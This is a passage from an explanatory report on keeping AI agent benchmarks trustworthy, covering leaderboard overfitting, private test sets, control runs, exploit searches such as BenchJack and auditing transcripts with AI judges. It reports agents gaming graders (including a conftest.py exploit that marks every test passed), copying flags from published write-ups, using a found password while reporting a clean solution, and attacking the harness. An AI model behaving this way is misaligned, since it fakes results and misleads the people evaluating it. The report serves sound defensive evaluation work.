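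With steps of 5 points between 0% and 100%, the leaderboard can change at most about 20 times after the first entry, however many systems developers submit. Random submissions almost always receive the same reply, so an attacker can't tell which were slightly better than average.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the published best stays close to the best true score among the systems submitted so far. For k submissions on n tasks, the error is at most on the order of

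(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee holds even if developers choose each submission in response to earlier replies. Because the number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hardly weakens the guarantee. But it requires far more tasks than agent benchmarks usually have. With 1,000 submissions and a 5-point step, a test needs about 50,000 tasks for the bound to guarantee an error below 10 points with 95% confidence. The bound covers the worst case, so the Ladder may also work well on smaller tests, but without that guarantee.

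The Ladder also withholds useful information. A developer whose system scores 45% when the leader is at 60% can't learn whether a change has helped. On the web shop's private set, a 5-point step is barely more than one flaw is worth. The designers would need a step nearer 20 points to exclude most lucky results, and then only very large improvements would show.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues instead propose letting a developer work freely with one set of data while the designers keep a second set private. When the developer submits a result, a program compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the program returns the score from the open set, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the private score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such replies. It also adds noise to the comparison,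 so no single private item can noticeably affect a reply.

The required size of the private set grows with the logarithm of the total number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the number that reveal a discrepancy. A developer can therefore check a huge number of sound results but only a limited number of overfitted ones. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues used random labels, which no method could predict better than chance. A developer who reused an ordinary holdout built a classifier that appeared to be 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, measured accuracy stayed near 50%.

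To use this method, the web shop's designers would treat the 100 public flaws as the open set and the 25 private ones as the holdout. The method assumes that the two sets are equally difficult and that the agent does not already know the public answers. If the agent has memorised the walkthroughs, nearly every submission will score very differently on the two sets and use up one of the limited replies. The designers would learn that something was wrong, but would soon have to write new private flaws.

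Both methods protect a leaderboard with a single ranking, but many leaderboards now report separate scores for different subjects, cost or safety. Allouah and Duchi asked how well private tests hold up when developers and users can rank systems by any weighted mixture of these scores. A system that could never win overall may rank first under some mixture, so more submissions cause the leaderboard to reveal new information.

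They proved that for any fixed number of criteria, the number of tasks needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of that logarithm, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Raising submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They split the test items into a reused part, which provided the attacker's feedback, and a held-out part. With restricted feedback, the attacker saw a new result only when it set a record for the overall score. With richer feedback, the attacker saw a submission's score on each criterion unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every criterion.

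| Benchmark | Attacker ranked first only on the reused items: overall records shown | Attacker ranked first only on the reused items: separate scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

These percentages come from 250 trials. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make or a careful organiser would allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. They also describe a version of the Ladder that handles several criteria and keeps a new result only if it clearly improves the best score under some weighting of the criteria.

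If the web shop's designers reported separate scores for just ten kinds of flaw, each score would cover only two or three of the 25 private flaws, and developers could almost work out which ones their agent had found.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by user votes. Users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. There is no fixed list of questions to leak, but developers can still test many models and publish only the best score.

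*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the Arena's organisers had let some companies test several unreleased models privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. The researchers also found that a few large companies received a disproportionate share of users' questions and votes, which they could use to train models for the Arena.

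The organisers replied that they had published their policy on testing unreleased models in 2024, and that it is not unfair to other companies if one company submits more models than they do. They also rejected the researchers' simulation of the advantage because it assumed all the variants were equally good. When variants differ in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one partly selects a model that users prefer, which is a legitimate use of the Arena.

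Both points can be true, since the highest of 27 scores normally reflects both quality and luck. The organisers could remove the luck by discarding the private votes after a company chooses its model, then scoring that model on new votes. This wouldn't help if the company released a different model. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version ranked far lower. The organisers then revised their policy.

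### Whether private tests last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 60 language-model benchmarks that major developers had cited in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores could no longer distinguish the best models, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test data private had no protective effect, which suggests that leaks are not the main reason benchmarks stop being useful. Benchmarks compiled by experts lasted better than those compiled by crowdworkers.

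A private benchmark can saturate without its tasks leaking. As models improve, the best ones eventually solve almost everything in a fixed set, so their scores bunch together at the top even if they have never seen the tasks. The result suggests that difficulty determines a benchmark's useful life more than secrecy does. But a study of saturation would treat a private benchmark that saturated with genuine scores the same as a public one that saturated with inflated scores. Distinguishing them would require scores on a new, matched set.

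Secrecy might also change what developers work on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI companies, investors, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers respond to benchmark scores over 40 rounds. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and product work. Companies can see how heavily a public benchmark weights skills such as coding or communication, while a private one hides both its tasks and these weights.

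Switching from public to private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few, depending on whether the hidden weights gave more credit to skills that customers wanted. A private test that rewards the wrong skills can therefore mislead buyers as much as a public one. The simulated companies also adjust their estimates of a benchmark's weights after every round by comparing their expected and actual scores, so the weights don't stay entirely secret. Dave and colleagues intend the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its results depend partly on weights they set by hand.

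Earlier evidence on reuse is reassuring. In 2019 researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that developers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the systems barely changed. If years of reuse had pushed lucky systems up the ranking, it should have changed much more. Another 2019 study compared public and final private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little severe overfitting.

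Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mostly pay attention to clear improvements over the best known result and so behave as if a Ladder were in place. Allouah and Duchi's attacks give reason to doubt that this behaviour protects leaderboards with many criteria. The older studies were also of systems trained on fixed datasets, so they can't show what happens when a language model's training data includes the test.

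Hardt has since written a book on the subject. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt now considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but believes they can be fixed.

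### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers, as with the hidden parts of SWE-bench Pro, and the test may contain many. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions from the public part of Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Outsiders could not have run that check on the held-back questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that relying on a trusted third party to run a private test also makes results harder to verify independently.

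Outsiders also have to trust the motives of whoever holds the test set, even when the holder has a conflict of interest, as Scale AI does. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems might have chosen differently had they known who was paying and who would see their work, and keeping the problems private did not give them this information.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but developers can't use for training, instead of keeping the questions secret. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate results that it then uses to write an answer. Designers would publish those numbers and the expected answer, but not the question's text, which normal training needs. Different models store different numbers, so the file would have to be converted for each one. An obvious weakness is that anyone who can continue from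 the stored results could ask the model to repeat the question, and might recover the text.

Delayed release is a simpler remedy. GSM1k, the private match for GSM8K, was due for release by a set date, or earlier if open models scored above 95%. After the release, outsiders can check the questions and rerun old models, but by then companies may already have used the scores to sell products. The designers also need a replacement for the released set. The web shop's designers could retire five private flaws at a time and add five new ones, although this would make scores harder to compare over time.

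An outside auditor can check a private test while it is still in use by reviewing a random sample of tasks, which keeps the rest hidden. If 10% of the answers in a large set are wrong, an auditor who checks 30 tasks has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, assuming they recognise wrong answers. Rajore and colleagues suggest that secure hardware and encryption could also help with such audits. The auditor needs to be independent of both the benchmark's holder and the companies whose models are tested. Dave and colleagues mention that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent testing. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw.

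Published hashes can stop the holder from quietly changing the test. Before the first run, the web shop's designers could put each private flaw, its reference solution and a long random string in a separate file and publish the 25 hashes. The random string prevents a developer who has guessed a flaw from using the hash to confirm the guess. When the designers retire a flaw, they release its file, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that nothing has changed since the first run. The hashes also make it harder to drop an inconvenient flaw, because everyone knows the set had 25. Hashes can't show whether an answer is right or whether a company saw the flaws early, so the designers would also have to publish who paid for the tasks and who had access to them.

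## Testing the benchmark before release and auditing its runs

Even on a private, renamed task, capturing the flag proves little if an agent can get it with an ordinary request. The web shop's designers can catch many such faults before release by running agents that should score zero. Other faults appear only when capable agents attempt the tasks, so the designers also need to record every run in full and read the records.

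### Control runs

The designers start by running the reference solution for each of the 125 tasks under the same limits that agents will face. Each solution should earn every flag. If one doesn't, either the task is broken or a limit is too tight.

The second control is an agent that does nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* includes this test in a checklist of 30 questions for designers, and treats any score above zero as a fault in the scoring. Failed and malformed attempts should also score zero. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) in web applications. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, report that two of its tasks had counted a failed login as a success.

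An agent that gives the same answer to every task is a stricter control. On many tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the grader only checked whether the agent's reply contained the right answer. A reply listing every number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no" and a few other words, would pass many of them.

On some benchmarks, a constant answer can score well without any fault in the grader. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) ask agents whether a known vulnerability in a component affects the software project that uses it. An agent that always answered "no" would be right in 70.7% of the 75 cases. One of the nine models tested, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 71.1%. Shi and colleagues therefore also ask for the reason, and report a measure on which the constant "no" scores zero.

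The third control is a capable agent that has the task description and its usual tools but no access to the target. If it submits a correct random flag, it must have got the flag from somewhere else. Milner and colleagues saw this happen by accident in one of their runs, when Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the website it was supposed to attack and took the flag from a write-up on the contest organisers' public GitHub page.

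In the web shop, this control would miss a model that has memorised only the route and input for task 37. The designers should also ask the agent to state where the flaw is and how to exploit it, and compare its answer with the reference solution. Some flaws are easy to guess, so asking the same questions about the private flaws shows how often guessing succeeds.

The designers should also check whether an ordinary customer could get the flag from the shop. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar audited agents' attacks on 54 web targets for the security company ProjectDiscovery and found six where the flag could be obtained without any exploitation. One displayed it after a normal purchase, another when someone requested an admin page, and another at the address /flag. A short script that creates an account, buys something and tries a few obvious addresses would have caught these three.

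### Searching for shortcuts

Because simple controls find only simple faults, the next step is to have an agent look for ways to score without solving the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through this search. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, noting every place where the grader reads anything a tested agent could have written. It then checks the code for eight classes of flaw, including reference answers that the tested agent can access, graders that execute the tested agent's text as code, and judge models that can treat its answer as instructions.

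Finally, BenchJack writes an exploit, a program that earns points without solving the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

In this scheme, a flaw is any design weakness that fits one of the eight classes, even if nobody could exploit it on its own. For example, unrestricted internet access counts whether or not the answers are online. The 219 flaws that BenchJack reported across ten popular benchmarks are therefore not necessarily 219 separate ways to cheat. BenchJack also built a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of the ten exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

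The exploit for SWE-bench Verified needs only nine lines of code. The benchmark runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's submitted fix, and the testing program automatically loads any file named conftest.py. The exploit adds a conftest.py that changes every test result to "passed". The harness restores the official test files before scoring but leaves this file in place.

Agents have gamed graders much less often than these exploits would allow. Hamin and Edelman report that in CAISI's logs, agents succeeded by gaming the grader in at least 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Those logs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may try it more often.

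BenchJack's developers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On those four, repeated searching and repairing reduced the share from near 100% to under 10% within three rounds, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

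Zero means that BenchJack could no longer build an exploit, but another tool or a person might still find one. The designers should rerun the reference solutions after every repair, since a stricter grader can easily reject valid solutions. Repairs achieved little on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Designers have to separate the agent and the grader where they share an environment. The web shop's grader should run on its own machine and receive only the submitted flag.

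A weak agent's success on a hard task can also be a sign of a faulty grader. In pilot runs of CVE-Bench, an agent based on the older model GPT-4o kept passing a task that required making the target application contact a forbidden server. This should have required the agent to build a malicious web server. Instead, the agent contacted the forbidden server itself, and it passed because the grader checked only that the server had been contacted. Version 2.0 accepts contact only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

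Another nine tasks required a time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query and infers the data from how long the database pauses. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, which appeared there even if it never ran. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Some of that drop may come from honest agents that could trigger a pause but not manage the harder step of extracting data.

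CVE-Bench's fixed secrets could have ended up in training data, so Zhu and colleagues also replaced them with values generated from a configurable seed when the environment starts. That seed has to stay secret, like the seed for the web shop's aliases.

### Isolating each run

VEX-Bench keeps its answers away from agents. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the build tools and a snapshot of the project. Shi and colleagues removed the project's version history and keep the labels and scoring files outside the container. The agent submits a classification and an explanation, so it has no tests to tamper with.

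Shi and colleagues left web search on because an agent has to look up what a vulnerability does before it can judge whether a project is affected. This was reasonable as long as the answers weren't online. Security specialists had written the labels, and Shi and colleagues checked the 75 public discussions that the cases came from. Only three discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, and none gave the label. They also asked two models, without web access, to continue the text of 19 of these discussions. The only match in 38 attempts was a phrase already in the prompt.

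That protection ends once the labels are public, and Shi and colleagues plan to release them with the benchmark. An agent with web search could then look them up, even if the container is well sealed. Designers can keep the labels private and score submissions themselves, or replace the live web with a saved collection of vulnerability reports. A saved collection also gives every agent the same sources, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether an agent can find good sources for itself.

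CAISI reviewed how agents used the internet in its own tests and found that they mostly installed software packages. In security tests they also read documentation and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorisations that helps with some cryptography challenges. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In security tests it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

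Restricting network access can make a score less realistic, since a real attacker has the whole web, but leaving it open makes the score harder to interpret. Milner and colleagues cite a CTFusion result in which adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, while several of its flags came from published solutions. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from useful documentation.

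As with renaming, the web shop's designers could use newly written flaws to separate the two effects. If the agent finds 14 of 25 with web access and 12 without, losing the web's legitimate help lowers its score by roughly 8 percentage points. A much larger drop on the public flaws would suggest that the agent had been looking up answers.

Designers should write whatever they decide into the benchmark's instructions. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

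### Reading the transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, and a few spot checks will probably miss rare cheating. CAISI therefore has several language models read each transcript. Each model also receives the task's original score, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. According to CAISI, each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages, which a person can check. CAISI counts a detection when the average confidence is at least 5.

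CAISI deliberately began with reviewer models that flagged too much, including, for example, every internet search. People sorted the results and used them to refine the rules. Cases where the models disagreed were especially helpful because they often showed that a rule was unclear. CAISI also stores the human verdicts to test later versions of the system against them.

A simpler keyword filter may not work. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported flags by searching the command that first produced each flag for certain words. Their filter picked out 29.0% of the unsupported flags but also 28.2% of the flags that followed a real attack, barely better than chance. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and expose an unprotected flag in another.

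Their full method, CTF-Abacus, reconstructs the order of events to find where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target before then. Two models from different companies label the steps. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the method's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning. They judged that the agent had worked out 115 of these, recalled nine and guessed one, and that another had leaked from the run. One case remained unclear.

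When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an executed attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points, and the ranking changed considerably. That rule is too strict for some tasks, because it also excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning. Crediting those would reduce the average drop from about 21 points to about 12. On CTFTiny, 8.6% of flags were supported by neither an executed attack nor sound reasoning, compared with 31.0% on Cybench, so designers can't apply one benchmark's correction to another.

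Koyalwar's audit found problems that a list of flags would not reveal. In one run, the agent's attack on the database was working at the sixth step, but at the eleventh it found an exposed password and used that to take the flag instead. Its final report described a clean solution and didn't mention the password. About a quarter of the runs Koyalwar checked for this obtained the flag through a side channel like this.

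Some agents also attacked the harness, most often when a task was impossible. In the cases Koyalwar examined, the agent had first concluded that the harness was part of the challenge. From inside the test environment, the harness looked like one more service on the network. Designers can reduce this confusion by telling agents which addresses are in scope, but they should also make the harness unreachable.

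Koyalwar argues that the agents weren't recalling solutions, because they had no source code or hints and every deployment had a new flag. But they often guessed the exact flaw at an endpoint straight away, which could come from general experience with similar sites or from having read about that target.

### Valid solutions that nobody expected

About half of the successful runs in Koyalwar's audit left the intended path, and 27% "of them" exploited a different flaw from the intended one. It is unclear whether "them" means all the successful runs or only those that left the path. Either way, a reviewer who treats every departure from the reference solution as cheating will penalise agents for finding real flaws that the designers missed.

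TarantuBench, a collection of about 10,000 generated web applications with one flaw each, checks the agent's method automatically in two ways. The application releases its flag only after the agent has passed milestones specific to the intended attack. The harness also compares the agent's requests with the expected route, type of input and order of steps, deliberately allowing small differences. The benchmark's creator says that neither check proves the agent used the intended technique, but that together they provide stronger evidence than the flag alone.

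For task 37, the milestones might be logging in, opening one of the agent's own orders and then requesting another customer's. An agent that reads the same order through a flaw in the search page would fail the milestone check even though it broke into the shop. An agent that follows a memorised walkthrough would pass both checks, so milestones help against accidental shortcuts but not against recall.

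It's safer to use the second check to select runs for review, and to give reviewers a separate label for solutions that are valid but unintended. Whether those solutions count depends on what the designers want to measure. If the web shop's score is meant to show how many ways into a shop an agent can find, finding a real flaw other than the intended one deserves credit. But a flaw in the search page shouldn't count towards a separate score for missing ownership checks.

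Clear instructions prevent some of these disputes. CAISI's agents had been crashing servers in CVE-Bench, which satisfied the grader without exploiting the intended vulnerability. CAISI now tells agents that they must exploit the described vulnerability and that any other method counts as a failure. This change also reduced false alarms from its reviewer models.

Multiple valid answers can cause the same problem in classification tasks. Shi and colleagues examined five VEX-Bench cases in which GPT-5.5 was marked as giving the wrong reason why a project was safe. In four of them, its reason was also defensible, but the scoring rules allowed only one reason.

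### How often an AI judge is wrong

An AI judge can only assess what the transcript contains. The transcript shows when an agent downloads a solution, but not necessarily when it recalls one, because recall requires no action. The agent's written reasoning might reveal the source, but some companies provide only a summary of their models' reasoning, and Koyalwar found that these summaries left out most of the useful detail. A single request to /orders?id=1042 is also much weaker evidence of recall than the long passages of copied code that Endor Labs found. Designers therefore need decoys and the recall gap as well as an AI judge.

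*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* tested its judge, HackDetect, against the researchers' hand labels for 53 runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions. HackDetect uses a language model to judge whether a run had access to a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. In some of the labelled runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

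| Human label | Flagged by HackDetect | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out honestly | 2 | 10 |
| Recalled without using any tools | 0 | 3 |

Of HackDetect's 31 detections, 29 were correct, a precision of 94%. It detected 29 of the 38 copied solutions, a recall of 76%. It flagged none of the three memorised solutions, which the researchers had placed outside its scope.

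When cheating is rare, most detections would be false alarms, as with hits on a weak decoy. HackDetect flagged two of the 12 honest runs, or about 17%. Suppose that agents cheat in 50 out of 1,000 runs on the web shop. At the same rates, the judge would catch about 38 of those but also flag about 158 of the 950 honest runs, so only 19% of its detections would be correct.

Even the 17% is very uncertain, because with only 12 honest runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. To show that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest runs, designers would need to test it on about 300 honest runs without a single false alarm. To estimate how much the judge misses, they also need people to label some of the runs it did not flag, without seeing its verdict first.

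### What to report

Readers need to know what an agent could access and how the designers arrived at the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends reporting which resources were visible or withheld, how many runs the evaluators audited, and how much any shortcut raised the score. Suppose one agent attempts each of the web shop's 125 tasks once. The designers' report might contain the following entries.

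| Item | Web-shop entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Shop 2.1, harness 1.4, with the exact model, agent software and test dates |
| Control runs | Reference solutions: 125 of 125 flags; do-nothing agent, agent without the target and ordinary customer: 0 each |
| Alias seed policy | New secret seeds for this round, the same for every agent; published when the round ends |
| Network access | The shop and an approved package server only |
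| Limits | 300 requests per task |
| Audit | AI judge flagged 9 of 81 passes and people confirmed 4; people also read 30 of the other 72 and found no cheating |
| Voided runs | 4 of 125, all on public tasks; the agent had read the flag from a log file |
| Public score before exclusions | 66 of 100 |
| Public score with voided runs as failures | 62 of 100 |
| Public score after closing the leak and rerunning those 4 tasks | 64 of 100 |
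| Private score | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Public-private gap | 4 points, with a 95% margin of about 21 |

The designers' report gives both corrections that Anthropic used on BrowseComp. One counts the voided runs as failures, and the other reruns those tasks with the leak closed. If the designers had instead dropped the four tasks, the agent would have scored 62 out of 96, or 64.6%. BenchJack's checklist warns against silently removing failed or crashed tasks, because the remaining tasks may be easier.

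The audit entry also shows how much cheating could remain. The audit found none in 30 of the 72 unflagged passes, but as many as five of the 72 could still involve cheating at the usual 95% confidence level. The 4-point gap is even less informative, and a reader who sees it without its margin of error might take it as evidence that the agent hadn't memorised the public tasks.

CAISI also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts, or a representative sample if some tasks have to stay private. The web shop's designers could release the transcripts of the public tasks and withhold those of the private tasks, which contain complete solutions. The public transcripts would still show the current aliases, so the designers should retire that round's seeds before publishing.
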